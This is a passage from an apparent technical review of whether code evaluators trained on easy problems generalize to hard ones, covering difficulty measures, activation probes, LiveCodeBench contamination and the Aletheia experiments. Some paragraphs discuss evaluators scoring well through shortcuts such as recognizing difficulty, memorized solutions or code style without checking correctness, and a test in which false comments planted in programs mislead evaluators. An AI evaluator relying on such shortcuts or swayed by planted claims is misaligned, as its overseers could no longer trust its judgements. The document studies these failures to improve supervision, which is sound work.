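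For some questions, grade level and measured difficulty differ sharply. One third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It fell in the hardest bin, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the harm done by a dam fell in the easiest bin.

To test transfer, Kordi and colleagues trained each of seven models, of up to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and compared its accuracy on the other nine bins before and after training. Gains were largest in neighbouring bins and shrank with distance from the training bin, and in some distant bins the trained model did worse than the untrained one. On a broad set of academic questions, for example, the benefit of training on the easiest bin faded quickly and was gone by the sixth. Gains shrank in both directions, so training on the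 hardest questions often failed to help with easy ones.

### Why the two studies disagree

Kordi and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the difficulty measure. If human ratings correlate weakly with what models get wrong, a split by school grade puts many questions that are easy for models into the hard group. Easy-to-hard transfer then looks good because the two groups are similarly difficult for the model. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Hase and colleagues also found high recovery when they split questions by description length, a model-based measure.

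Ten bins also allow a wider gap in difficulty, between the bottom 10% and the top 10% of questions instead of the bottom and top 30%. Transfer should be weakest across the widest gap. Hase and colleagues saw some decline in transfer when they moved from eighth-grade to third-grade examples.

The baselines may matter more. Hase and colleagues used a model without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Across all difficulties, it solved only 4.8% of arithmetic problems without examples and 56.2% with eight examples. Kordi and colleagues started with instruction-tuned models, which already answer such questions fairly well.

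An invented example shows how much this can change the result. One model scores 50% on hard questions without training, 68% after easy training and 70% after hard training. Easy training adds 18 of the 20 points that hard training adds, so it recovers 0.9 of the gap. Another model scores 72%, 71% and 73%. Easy training lowers its score by one point and hard training raises it by one, so the recovered gap is −1. Easy training ends two points behind hard training for both models, but the recovered gap makes it look successful only for the first.

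Training methods differed too. A few examples in a prompt leave the model's weights unchanged, so they can't erase anything it knows. Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights over five passes through each bin. When they first trained on the original answers or solutions from the mathematics set, every model did worse than it had without training, so they switched to solutions the models had written. Some of the losses in distant bins may likewise come from fine-tuning damage rather than the difficulty gap.

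Hase and colleagues also ran a lighter form of fine-tuning on 160 examples. Recovery stayed between 70% and 100% on three of their four sets but was lower on arithmetic. Changing the weights therefore doesn't always prevent transfer.

Both studies trained models to answer questions. Neither trained an evaluator or used contest code, so their results can't establish whether a code evaluator trained on easy problems will work well on hard ones. Training an evaluator is closer to the method of Kordi and colleagues, because it usually changes the model's weights. The evaluator's starting point may be closer to that of the models in Hase and colleagues' study, because prompted models judged the Codeforces programs of Bouras and colleagues only moderately better than chance, which leaves a lot of room for training to help.

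### Reading difficulty from a model's activations

When a language model processes a problem, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights chosen to predict some property of the text. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) fitted probes on 60 models to predict the difficulty scores in Easy2Hard-Bench, the collection by Ding and colleagues. The activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer.

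The highest rank correlation between a probe's predictions and the difficulty scores was 0.81 for Codeforces problems, 0.88 for school mathematics contests and 0.58 for arithmetic word problems. The scores for the arithmetic problems came from models' results, and the others came from human results. Larger models gave better predictions, most clearly for Codeforces.

Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent difficulty for humans better than difficulty for models. But the two kinds of score come from different problems, and arithmetic word problems may vary less in difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues removed this confound by using both kinds of score on the same contest mathematics problems. The correlation was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate.

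That comparison supports the earlier claim, but noise exaggerates the difference. A success rate based on five attempts is partly luck, which no probe can predict. The lowest figure, 0.40, came from GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning effort, with five attempts per problem, and it probably solved most of the problems. But even with 50 attempts, the small Qwen models reached only 0.64.

A method can correlate highly with human difficulty without much understanding of the problem. One that looks only at which words appear in a mathematics problem reached correlations of 0.72 to 0.74. Words can reveal the topic and perhaps the level of the contest. The same may be true of Codeforces, where segment trees and dynamic programming tend to appear in problems with high difficulty ratings.

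The probe results also suggest that human and model difficulty become less correlated as models improve. As GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort increased, the correlation between human difficulty and the probe's predictions of model difficulty fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. A ranking based on an older or weaker model may therefore go out of date in a way that a human ranking does not.

An evaluator that recognises hard problems could do well in a test without examining the code. Correct programs are rarer on hard problems, so it could give every program for such a problem a low score and classify most of them correctly. On LiveCodeBench, a probe that saw only the problem could predict whether Qwen2.5-Coder-3B would solve it within five attempts. Given one problem that the model solved and one that it didn't, the probe ranked them correctly 91% of the time. Recognising difficulty would improve an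 evaluator's accuracy over programs for different problems, but wouldn't help with best-of-N, where all the candidates answer the same problem.

### Circular hard sets

Problems selected because a generator fails on them will, almost by definition, give poor best-of-N results. If 5% of a generator's programs for a problem are correct, 16 samples include at least one correct program only 56% of the time. If 30% are correct, 16 samples almost always include one. Strict accuracy would therefore be lower on the first problem even if the evaluator judged individual programs equally well on both.

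Reusing the same samples to test the evaluator makes this worse. In the example of 1,000 equally difficult problems, the 168 "hard" ones had no correct program among their five, so an evaluator choosing among those five would score zero on all 168. With five new programs per problem, about 83% of the "hard" problems would have at least one correct candidate. Researchers should therefore measure difficulty with one batch of programs and test the evaluator with another.

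Fresh samples don't remove errors that the generator and evaluator share. In the sorted-list task, a generator might think the rule against "more than 1 duplicate" forbids any repeated number, and write programs that wrongly reject the list 1, 2, 2. An evaluator built from the same base model could misread the rule in the same way and prefer those programs to correct ones. If the hard set is made up of problems the generator fails, it would include many such cases. The evaluator's poor result would then reflect the shared misunderstanding, and might be little evidence of whether its training on easy problems carried over.

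The effect on the Supervision Gap Recovered is harder to predict. The shared error lowers the untrained evaluator's accuracy, and it may lower the accuracy of the easy-trained and hard-trained evaluators by different amounts. The ratio falls if only training on hard problems corrects the misreading, and it could rise if training on either kind does.

Measuring difficulty with models from other families reduces the problem. Kordi and colleagues checked their difficulty bins with newer Qwen3 models that hadn't contributed to the difficulty estimates, and accuracy still fell from the easiest bin to the hardest. That supports the ranking, but older Qwen models were probably on the leaderboard, so it isn't a test on unrelated models. A stronger check for code would re-estimate difficulty without any model related to the generator or the evaluator and see whether the result changes.

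Mislabelled questions also concentrate in a hard set chosen from models' results, because a question with a wrong answer key looks almost impossible. Kordi and colleagues found five mislabelled questions in the hardest bin of arithmetic problems, less than 4% of the bin. In code benchmarks, the equivalent fault is a test that rejects correct programs. Researchers should check by hand at least some of the problems that no model solves.

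### Whose difficulty matters?

Kordi and colleagues object that difficulty for humans may not match difficulty for models. The question about the rolling ball would count as easy by school grade, although large models fail it. Contest ratings can instead overstate difficulty when a highly rated problem needs only a standard method that the model has learned. On this view, an easy-to-hard test should be based on how hard the problems are for models.

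The counter-argument is that the measure of difficulty should fit the purpose of the test. Hase and colleagues define easy and hard by people's ability to label the data correctly, because the supervision problem arises where people can't. If people can easily label a question, researchers can add it to the training data even if models often fail on it, so there is no practical reason to hold back the rolling-ball question. A hard set chosen by models' failures could contain many such questions, and poor transfer to them would be a nuisance but not evidence that people could no longer supervise the models.

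As a partial compromise, Hase and colleagues measured description length with small models, which stood in for people, and then tested a much larger model on the problems the small ones found hard. This imitates a supervisor who knows less than the system being supervised. The imitation is good only if small models fail on the same problems as people, and the weak correlations that Kordi and colleagues found give reason to doubt that.

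Researchers testing a code evaluator should therefore use a human measure of difficulty to choose which labels to withhold, then use the model's results to identify which of the withheld problems are informative. For example, they could train on problems with low Codeforces ratings, test on problems with high ones, and report results separately for the high-rated problems on which an untrained evaluator does badly. Those problems are hard for people, and the evaluator has room to improve on them, provided that the generator occasionally solves them.

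## Release dates and contamination

Researchers use a problem's release date to control for the chance that a language model remembers the problem from training. Developers train a model on text collected up to a certain date, the training cutoff, so that text can't include a problem published later. It may include an older test problem, often along with accepted programs and an explanation of the method. Researchers call this overlap between test problems and training text contamination. A release date doesn't measure difficulty, since a contest's easiest and hardest problems appear on the same day.

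A new problem can still be a close variant of an old one. Suppose a 2026 contest asks for the highest total price of two different items in a shop. This is the older problem of finding the largest sum of two numbers in a list, with a story added, so a memorized solution still works. Comparing the wording of the two problems would probably miss the match. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, describes checks on the origin and wording of its practice problems, but acknowledges that they don't rule out rewritten or equivalent ones. One of its sources supplies rewritten problems from APPS, Codeforces and other collections, so an old problem can appear with a recent date.

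### How LiveCodeBench grades and dates problems

LiveCodeBench is the standard benchmark for testing code models on recent problems. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) built it from 511 problems in contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, and used the contest date as each problem's release date. To test a model on unseen problems, they keep only those released after its training cutoff. If the developer hasn't published a cutoff, they use the model's release date, which is safer because it falls after the cutoff.

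The problems come from three sites, each with its own difficulty scale:

| Site | Contests | Easy | Medium | Hard | Problems per tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode | Weekly and biweekly | Site's label | Site's label | Site's label | 79, 113, 43 |
| AtCoder | Beginner | Below 200 | 200 to 399 | 400 to 500 | 99, 91, 77 |
| Codeforces | Divisions 3 and 4 | 800 | Above 800, up to 1000 | Above 1000, up to 1300 | 4, 2, 3 |

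Jain and colleagues left out harder problems because the models of the time could solve hardly any of them, so "hard" is a modest standard here. Every Codeforces problem in the set would count as easy in LiveCodeBench Pro, whose easy tier extends to a rating of 2000.

The same difficulty label can also mean different things on different sites. Li, Lv and colleagues (*Scaling Data Difficulty*, 2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on recent LiveCodeBench problems. It solved 99% of the easy problems from AtCoder but 84% of those from LeetCode, and 15% of the hard problems from AtCoder but 5% of those from LeetCode. The tests also differ, because AtCoder publishes its hidden tests and LeetCode doesn't. For LeetCode problems, Jain and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write programs that generate test inputs. If these tests were too lenient, they would have raised the LeetCode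 scores, so leniency can't explain why those scores are lower.

### Evidence that models remember old problems

Jain and colleagues found that a DeepSeek base model with 33 billion parameters solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September, the month the model was released. The version trained to follow instructions also did much worse on problems published after August. GPT-4o did worse on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onwards, which matches its official training data cutoff. Mistral's Codestral scored 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

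Other models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro, showed no comparable fall on the same problems, which makes harder contests a less likely explanation for the DeepSeek models' drop. The DeepSeek models' scores on AtCoder problems also stayed fairly steady, so the drop did not extend to all contest sites. DeepSeek's developers had noticed unusually high scores on the July and August LeetCode contests and acknowledged that contamination was possible.

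The evidence for Codestral is weaker. Only about 100 of the 511 problems were in its later window, so the difference between its two scores has a standard error of about five points, and a fall of eight points could be chance.

An extended version, *LiveCodeBench* by Jain, Han and colleagues (2025), adds Anthropic's Claude 3 models to the list, reporting that their scores fall on LeetCode problems released after April 2024. The earlier version gave their cutoff as August 2023. If that date is right, memorization can't explain good results on problems from the eight months in between, and the later fall must have another cause. The extended version also reports no significant monthly variation for the same models. Each of its time windows contains about 40 LeetCode problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of eight points, and a single moderate fall could easily be due to chance.

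Newer models show the pattern too. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) adapted LiveCodeBench to twelve programming languages and tested 24 models. The ten best models scored higher on older problems, and their monthly scores fell in steps around their training cutoffs.

### LiveCodeBench in 2026

According to the website systems-analysis.ru, the latest public release in July 2026 was release_v6, which has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. A model with a training cutoff after April 2025 may have seen any of these problems, so the public set has none that are sure to be new to it.

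The name "LiveCodeBench v6" is also ambiguous. It can mean all 1,055 problems or just the 175 that the release added. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* uses it for 454 problems from August 2024 to May 2025. Two scores reported on "v6" may therefore come from mostly different problems.

*BenchEvolver* (2026) reports that the strongest models solve over 99% of the benchmark's easy problems and over 90% on average across the difficulty tiers. It classes 57 of the 80 hard problems added in release_v6 as saturated for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, meaning that these models solve them too reliably for the problems to be a useful test. It is unclear how much of this performance comes from skill and how much from memorization, since the problems had been public for about a year or more.

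On a saturated benchmark, the generator solves nearly every problem, so it produces few wrong programs for the evaluator to reject. An experimenter can get enough wrong programs by using an older, weaker generator. But an evaluator built from a current model may still have been trained on all the problems.

### How contamination affects an evaluator test

Suppose a generator would normally write 2 correct programs out of 16 for a hard problem, but writes 14 because it has memorized a published solution. A random pick then succeeds 87.5% of the time instead of 12.5%. Comparing the evaluator with a random pick reveals this increase, but not whether the evaluator relies on style. The memorized programs may share the style of published solutions, while the wrong ones are the generator's own attempts, so an evaluator could tell them apart by style alone.

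Memorized programs can also help the evaluator directly. If its base model saw accepted programs for a problem during training, the evaluator can give a high score to any candidate that resembles them without working out whether the candidate is correct. This method fails when an incorrect program closely resembles a correct one, as the faulty loop for the largest sum does. It might also lead the evaluator to reject a correct program that uses an unusual method.

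One of Jain and colleagues' tasks is close to evaluation, though they didn't test evaluators. A model reads a program that a person submitted to LeetCode, along with an input, and predicts the output. The instruction-trained DeepSeek model did worse on newer problems in this task too. Having seen a problem apparently helps a model follow programs written to solve it, and evaluators also have to follow programs.

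Contamination can also vary with difficulty. Textbook exercises, which are mostly easy, and well-known olympiad problems, which are hard but have many published explanations, leave more traces in the training data than less famous problems at either level. In LiveCodeBench, the uneven mix of sites could have a similar effect. LeetCode supplied 43% of the easy problems in the 2024 set, 55% of the medium ones and 35% of the hard ones. If memorization added 30 points to a model's score on LeetCode problems and nothing elsewhere, it would raise the three tiers by about 13, 16 and 10 points, making the drop from medium to hard look six points larger than it is.

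A problem's release date has to be compared with the training cutoffs of both the generator and the evaluator. If the generator's cutoff is June 2024 and the evaluator's is December 2024, the generator can't have memorized a solution to a problem published in September 2024, but the evaluator may have been trained on one. Only problems published after December 2024 are new to both. The labelled programs used to train the evaluator can move this date later. If they include problems from March 2025, the test problems need to come from April or later. Keeping the evaluator's training and test problems separate, as Aletheia does, doesn't rule out that the base model was trained on the test problems earlier.

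If the difficulty measure comes from models' results, the training cutoffs of those models also matter. A hard problem that the models remember will look easy, so it may end up in the evaluator's training set as an easy problem.

### When the problems change over time

Comparing scores before and after a cutoff assumes that the two sets of problems are otherwise similar, but LiveCodeBench's newer problems are harder. Of the 511 problems in the 2024 version, 36% were easy, 40% medium and 24% hard. The 175 problems added in release_v6 include 43 easy, 52 medium and 80 hard ones, so 46% are hard. A model that solves 90% of easy problems, 50% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones would score 55% on the first set and 42% on the second, a 13-point drop without any contamination.

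Comparing the tiers separately removes most of this effect, but the mix of sites within a tier also changes. AtCoder supplied 63% of the hard problems in 2024 and, judging by the percentages Li and colleagues report, 75% of those added in release_v6. Their model did better on AtCoder's hard problems than on LeetCode's, so this change would raise its score on the hard tier and could hide a drop caused by the model having memorized fewer of the newer problems. The boundaries between tiers may also move, because Jain and colleagues say they adjust the difficulty settings between updates.

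Comparing several models doesn't always show whether lower scores on newer problems are due to contamination or to harder problems. Ivanova and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters on Python problems from two successive periods. All four scored 3 to 7 points lower on problems from February to May 2025 than on those from October 2024 to February 2025. Over nearly the same period, the older Qwen2.5-Coder-32B stayed at about 27.5%, and the small model Seed-Coder-8B rose from 19.8% to 22.1%.

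This looks like contamination in the Qwen3 models, but it could also mean that the medium and hard problems became harder. The two weaker models probably solved mostly easy problems, so that change would barely have affected their scores. A comparison model should be about as capable as the suspected model but have a different training cutoff.

### Separating difficulty from date

Now suppose that an experimenter tests an evaluator trained on easy problems. The easy test problems come mainly from an old archive, and the hard ones mainly from recent contests. For each problem, the evaluator has to give a correct program a higher score than a wrong one. These invented results show the share of pairs it gets right, with the number of problems in brackets:

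| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | All dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% (800) | 74% (200) | 86.8% |
| Hard | 86% (200) | 70% (800) | 73.2% |

The evaluator scores 4 points lower on hard problems than on easy ones from the same period. The last column shows a larger drop of 13.6 points because more of the hard problems are new, and the evaluator scores 16 points lower on new problems than on old ones at both difficulty levels. Easy problems are 80% old and hard ones 20% old, so the date contributes 0.6 × 16 = 9.6 points to the overall drop, and difficulty contributes the other 4.

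The full table suggests that the evaluator performs poorly on new problems of any difficulty. An experimenter who saw only the last column would instead conclude that it generalizes poorly from easy to hard problems. Giving old and new problems equal weight in both rows corrects the comparison, and the evaluator then scores 82% on easy problems and 78% on hard ones.

To find out why new problems are harder for the evaluator, the experimenter could run a second evaluator of similar ability whose training cutoff comes before all of the problems. If its accuracy also falls by 16 points from the old problems to the new ones, the new problems are simply harder to judge. If it falls by 5 points, then about 11 of the first evaluator's 16 points are probably due to memory.

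Experimenters are most likely to neglect the cell with new, easy problems, because old archives have plenty of easy problems. Because that cell has only 200 problems, the 4-point gap between easy and hard new problems has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The table shows that most of the apparent drop comes from the date, but it can't show whether difficulty also contributes.

### Making harder problems from old ones

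*BenchEvolver* describes a way to produce new problems without waiting for new contests. A language model changes the reference solution of an existing problem so that the original method no longer works, then writes a problem statement and tests to fit the new solution. For example, the largest-sum problem could become one in which the numbers change 200,000 times and the program must print the largest sum after each change. Running the original loop after every change would take about 40 billion steps for a full-length list. A segment tree that stores the two largest values in each range takes about 18 steps per change.

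Starting from the solution makes it easier to keep the statement, the program and the tests consistent. As a check, a model given only the statement writes a slow but simple program, and the system compares the program's outputs with those of the new solution. Other models then attempt the problem, and the system keeps it only if they fail more often than on the original. In several runs on LiveCodeBench, a separate model judged between 90% and 98% of the accepted problems valid, compared with 79% when the statement came first.

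The new problems were much harder for current models. The average score of eight models fell from 96.5% on 23 medium originals to 69.6% on their 35 variants, and from 87.0% on 43 hard originals to 45.7% on 55 variants. The resulting benchmark, LiveCodeBench-Plus, combines 64 of the new problems with 27 difficult originals. Scores range from 27.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 62.6% for GPT-5.5.

The way problems were selected exaggerates the drop, because the originals were ones that models solved and the variants were ones that models failed. Human judgements still support a real increase in difficulty. Six expert competitors, who weren't told which problems were originals, put the typical Codeforces rating at about 1100 for the originals and about 2100 for the variants in a wider sample.

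The drop can't measure contamination because the variants are both newer and harder than the originals, so it combines the effects of lost memory and greater difficulty. Isolating the effect of memory would require variants that are new but equally hard. For example, a variant could ask for the smallest sum instead of the largest. A program recalled from the original would then fail, but the reasoning would be no harder.

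Evolved problems could be more useful for testing whether an evaluator relies on recognition. The solution to the original problem is familiar and well written, but wrong or too slow for the evolved one. An experimenter could include it among the candidates and count how often the evaluator prefers it to a correct program.

### Collecting fresh hard problems

Li and colleagues built MicroCoder, a training set of 13,300 real contest problems chosen to be recent and hard. GPT-4o rated each problem from 1 to 5 on five aspects of difficulty, with 80% of the weight on the complexity of the algorithm and the work of implementing it. To choose a cutoff for removing easy problems, they compared these ratings with a small model's success in four attempts at each problem in a sample from LiveCodeBench, and settled on 2.5. On LiveCodeBench, removing everything rated below 2.5 discarded 30% of the problems,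 including more than 65% of the easy ones.

They also compared the training problems with the test set by looking for shared sequences of 16 words or symbols. About 3% of the AtCoder training problems exceeded their similarity limit, but none was identical to a test problem. Like the checks in *Rufus-Air*, this comparison can miss an old problem that has been rewritten with a new story.

The 4-billion-parameter model solved 41.3% of medium problems and 12.2% of hard ones in release_v6 after training on MicroCoder, compared with 32.2% and 10.0% after training on DeepCoder, an established set. The gain on medium problems is substantial, but the gain on hard problems is the difference between 39 and 32 successful attempts out of 320.

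Li and colleagues credit both difficulty and recency, and argue that recent problems are "inherently harder" because models have seen less of them. This treats unfamiliarity as a kind of difficulty, a confusion the two-by-two table is meant to prevent. Their results only partly separate difficulty from recency. Filtering each of two older datasets for difficulty raised an 8-billion-parameter model's overall score by 1.7 points, but no experiment varied the age of the problems while holding difficulty constant.

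They also describe the test problems as strictly unseen. The model's name, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, suggests a July 2025 version, which is later than the last problem in release_v6. Under the LiveCodeBench rule, the problems would count as unseen only if the developer had published a training cutoff earlier than their release dates. Possible contamination matters less for the comparison between MicroCoder and DeepCoder, because both runs started from the same model and would share any earlier memory of the problems.

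MicroCoder trains generators, but an evaluator trained on a similar collection would gain labelled examples of recent hard problems. This would move its effective cutoff forward to the release date of the newest problem in the collection, so testing it on unseen problems would require problems from later contests.

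## Hard problems and hard judgements

Tiers, ratings, solution lengths and models' results all describe how hard a problem is to solve. An evaluator's task is instead to tell a correct program from wrong ones, and how hard that is depends largely on what the wrong programs look like.

### An easy problem that is hard to judge

An invented easy problem gives the start and end times of two meetings and asks whether they overlap. If the first meeting runs from `s1` to `e1` and the second from `s2` to `e2`, a correct program can end with this line:

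```python
print("yes" if s1 < e2 and s2 < e1 else "no")
```

Another program checks whether the first meeting starts or ends during the second:

```python
print("yes" if s2 < s1 < e2 or s2 < e1 < e2 else "no")
```

This sounds reasonable, but it wrongly prints "no" when the first meeting starts before the second and ends after it. With random times, that happens in one test out of six, so the program passes about 83% of tests. Most beginners could solve the problem, but many experienced programmers would probably miss the mistake.

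One hard problem is to count the ways to cover a board with dominoes, where each side of the board can be up to 12 squares long. An efficient program works through the board row by row and keeps a separate count for every pattern of dominoes that stick out into the next row. The problem statement gives 36 as the number of coverings for a 4-by-4 board. A generator that can't produce the efficient program might write one that treats each of the eight dominoes on that board as a free choice between lying flat and standing upright, which gives 2⁸ = 256. An evaluator can reject that program after this one calculation, because 256 doesn't match 36, even if the evaluator couldn't solve the problem itself.

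A stronger generator would use the row-by-row method even in its wrong programs, perhaps with a mistake in one of the patterns. The problem would be the same, but the wrong programs would be much harder to spot. "Hard" can therefore describe the problem, the comparison between programs, or the generator that wrote them. In practice, a test that changes one of these often changes the others.

### Training on easy comparisons

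In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained evaluators on easy comparisons and tested them on hard ones. They collected 4,903 contest problems and sampled programs in Python, C++ and Java from eight openly available models. Four were weak generators with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four were larger models from the same families with 27 to 70 billion.

The evaluator gets a problem and a list of two to five programs from one generator, exactly one of which passes every test. It writes out its reasoning and then picks one program as correct. All four list lengths are equally common, so a random pick is correct (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)/4 = 32.1% of the time.

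For training, Venkatkrishna and colleagues used 50,000 lists from weak generators in which every wrong program passed at most half of the tests. They then tested on problems that were absent from the training lists, with 3,000 lists in each of these sets:

| Test set | Generators | Tests passed by wrong programs | Problems | Average program length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out | Weak | 0 to 50% | 456 | 236 tokens |
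| Stronger generators | Strong | 0 to 50% | 151 | 287 tokens |
| Hard | Weak | 70 to 90% | 137 | 186 tokens |

Each problem has about 25 tests, so a wrong program in the training lists fails at least 13 of them, while one in the hard set fails between three and seven. The faulty meeting program would belong in the hard set. The faulty loop for the largest sum passes 95% of its tests and would appear in neither, so the hard set leaves out the wrong programs that pass the most tests.

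The test pass rate is an imperfect guide to how hard a wrong program is to recognise. If the right answer is "no" in 80% of a problem's tests, a program that always prints "no" passes 80% of them, though it is obviously wrong. A program that uses the right method but runs slightly too slowly is harder to spot, yet it may fail every large test and pass only half of the tests overall. But the programs in the hard set resemble each other more closely than those in the other sets. Venkatkrishna and colleagues used a separate model to turn each program into a list of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were. The average similarity was 0.93 in the hard set and 0.89 in the held-out set.

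### How much skill carried over

Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained evaluators of three sizes by reinforcement learning. For each training list, the evaluator wrote 16 answers and received a reward for those that named the correct program. They also varied the length of the reasoning it could write during training. The table shows how often each evaluator picked the correct program:

| Parameters | Reasoning during training | Held-out | Stronger generators | Hard |
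|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Short explanation | 38.8% | 40.5% | 31.2% |
| 1.5 billion | Trace up to 4,096 tokens | 42.7% | 40.7% | 36.3% |
| 1.5 billion | Trace up to 8,192 tokens | 46.8% | 43.7% | 41.6% |
| 1.5 billion | Trace up to 16,384 tokens | 49.6% | 46.1% | 40.7% |
| 7 billion | Short explanation | 57.7% | 51.8% | 38.6% |
| 7 billion | Trace up to 4,096 tokens | 59.5% | 55.0% | 46.7% |
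| 7 billion | Trace up to 8,192 tokens | 65.0% | 57.0% | 53.2% |
| 7 billion | Trace up to 16,384 tokens | 74.8% | 67.3% | 53.1% |
| 14 billion | Short explanation | 63.5% | 55.1% | 44.2% |
| 14 billion | Trace up to 4,096 tokens | 73.2% | 65.0% | 54.6% |
| 14 billion | Trace up to 8,192 tokens | 78.4% | 69.9% | 61.7% |
| 14 billion | Trace up to 16,384 tokens | 88.0% | 83.7% | 66.8% |

The best evaluator lost 21 points on hard comparisons but only about 4 on programs from stronger generators. It still scored 66.8% on the hard comparisons, far better than a random pick, so much of what it learned from easy comparisons was useful on hard ones.

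Small evaluators lose fewer points because they start with a smaller lead over a random pick. A fairer comparison is the share of each evaluator's lead on the held-out lists that remains on the hard ones. For the 14-billion-parameter evaluator, that share was 38% with short explanations, 55% with traces of up to 4,096 tokens and 64% with traces of up to 8,192. The two smaller sizes also kept about 64% at 8,192 tokens. Longer reasoning thus seems to help the evaluators transfer their skill to hard problems, as well as making them better in general. Part of the gain from short explanations to traces may come from the base model, because Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained the two kinds of evaluator from different ones.

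The last doubling of trace length, from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens, added about 10 points on held-out lists for both larger evaluators. On hard lists, it added 5 points for the largest evaluator and nothing for the other two, which doesn't fit the paper's description of steady gains on the hard set from further increases in trace length.

The largest evaluator sometimes failed on the hard set because its response contained no readable answer, which counts as wrong. With the longest traces, this happened in nearly 10% of its responses to hard lists and about 2% of its responses to held-out lists. Many of these responses probably ran out of space. Among responses with a readable answer, it was right 74% of the time on hard lists and 90% on held-out ones, a drop of 16 points, compared with 21 when all responses are counted. The lists it left unanswered may have been the most difficult ones, in which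 case 16 points is too low.

The margins of error are also too narrow. Venkatkrishna and colleagues give ±0.7 points for the 66.8%, treating all 3,000 lists as independent, but those lists cover only 137 problems, or about 22 lists per problem. If the evaluator tends to get all the lists for a problem right or all of them wrong, the margin could be more than three points. A margin that wide would still be too small to explain the 21-point drop, but it would make one-point differences between training methods meaningless.

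### Better training helped mostly on easy comparisons

Training methods that use less compute did about as well as the full method on hard comparisons. With 14 billion parameters and long traces, an evaluator trained on a fixed collection of good and bad answers scored 67.6% on the hard set, and one trained only on its own correct answers scored 65.2%. On the held-out lists, where comparisons are easier, they scored 82.6% and 75.6%, against 88.0% for the full method. The full method beat the weaker alternative by 12 points on easy comparisons but by less than 2 on hard ones. A researcher who chose a training method by its accuracy on held-out lists would use about five times as much compute per training step as with the fixed collection, and gain no accuracy on hard comparisons.

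Ranking the programs was even harder. Venkatkrishna and colleagues had the evaluators compare programs in pairs and checked whether the resulting order matched the order of test pass rates, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. The best evaluator scored 60 on held-out lists and 31 on hard ones. A low score on the hard lists is partly reasonable, because the evaluator has to rank a program that fails four tests above one that fails six, and those numbers depend on which tests someone happened to write.

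The experiment has no evaluator trained only on hard comparisons, so the Supervision Gap Recovered can't be calculated. The closest substitutes are the 1.5-billion-parameter evaluators that Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained on a mixture of comparisons, a quarter of them hard. The one trained with the full method scored 39.1% on the hard set. The corresponding evaluators trained only on easy comparisons scored between 36.3% and 41.6%, depending on trace length, but Venkatkrishna and colleagues don't state the trace length for the mixture. For the other training methods, the mixture changed accuracy on the hard set by less than 2 points in either direction.

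This result is only weak evidence that easy comparisons were nearly as good for training as a mixture that included hard ones. A model this small was never far above chance on the hard set, and it may be unable to make such fine distinctions however it is trained. The same experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model would be much more informative.

### Short programs, hard comparisons

Ranking Aletheia's test sets by program length would make the hard set look easiest. Its programs are the shortest, averaging 186 tokens, while those from stronger generators are the longest, averaging 287. Yet the best evaluator did far worse on the hard set than on either of the others.

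The hard set may be short because its problems are easy. A weak generator is most likely to write several nearly correct programs when the problem is simple. If the problems are easy, Aletheia measures hard judgements on problems that most contestants would solve, and its 21-point drop is weak evidence about problems with high ratings.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues report no problem ratings that would show whether the hard comparisons really come from easier problems. Ratings do exist for many of the problems, which come from CodeContests, a large collection of contest problems and human submissions. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced CodeContests, says that the collection's Codeforces problems come with difficulty ratings. Someone with the published lists could therefore look up the ratings and check.

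### Few hard judgements in ordinary best-of-N

Venkatkrishna and colleagues also tested their evaluators on ordinary best-of-N selection. A 7-billion-parameter programming model wrote 16 programs for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. Choosing a program at random solved 15.6% of the problems, and perfect selection would have solved 26.2%. Choosing with the best evaluator solved 24.8%, which gave about 87% of the possible improvement over random selection.

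That is much better than its result on the hard lists, but best-of-N was an easier test. On problems with at least one correct program, a random pick already succeeded about 60% of the time, so the generator usually solved most of these problems. The wrong candidates were also whatever the generator happened to write, and many of them probably failed most of the tests. An evaluator can therefore be accurate at best-of-N and still judge near-miss programs poorly, because it seldom has to judge them.

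### Programs from stronger generators

Strong models usually write much better programs, but Venkatkrishna and colleagues kept the quality of the wrong programs fixed by using only those that passed at most half of the tests. The small loss on stronger generators therefore shows that the evaluators could handle programs from larger models when the mistakes were equally serious.

False claims about the programs lowered the best evaluator's accuracy by about as much, from 88.0% to 83.7%. Venkatkrishna and colleagues added these claims as comments in another test set, saying, for example, that a wrong program was the contest site's own solution or that a correct program contained an error. The smallest evaluator, with traces of up to 4,096 tokens, dropped slightly below chance on these lists.

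The drop on stronger generators also varied with the evaluator's base model. When Venkatkrishna and colleagues repeated the training with Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model from a different family, the resulting evaluator scored 86.2% on held-out lists, 74.1% on stronger generators and 67.7% on hard comparisons. Its 12-point drop on stronger generators was nearly three times that of the best evaluator in the main experiment. The strong generators' programs were about 20% longer than those in the held-out set, which suggests that their problems were also more complicated.

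Stronger generators had a much larger effect when nobody controlled how wrong their programs were. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 26 models pairs of programs for LiveCodeBench problems and asked which program was correct. Most were general language models that were only prompted to act as judges. One program in each pair passed all the tests, and the other failed at least one. Each judge saw the pair in both orders, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

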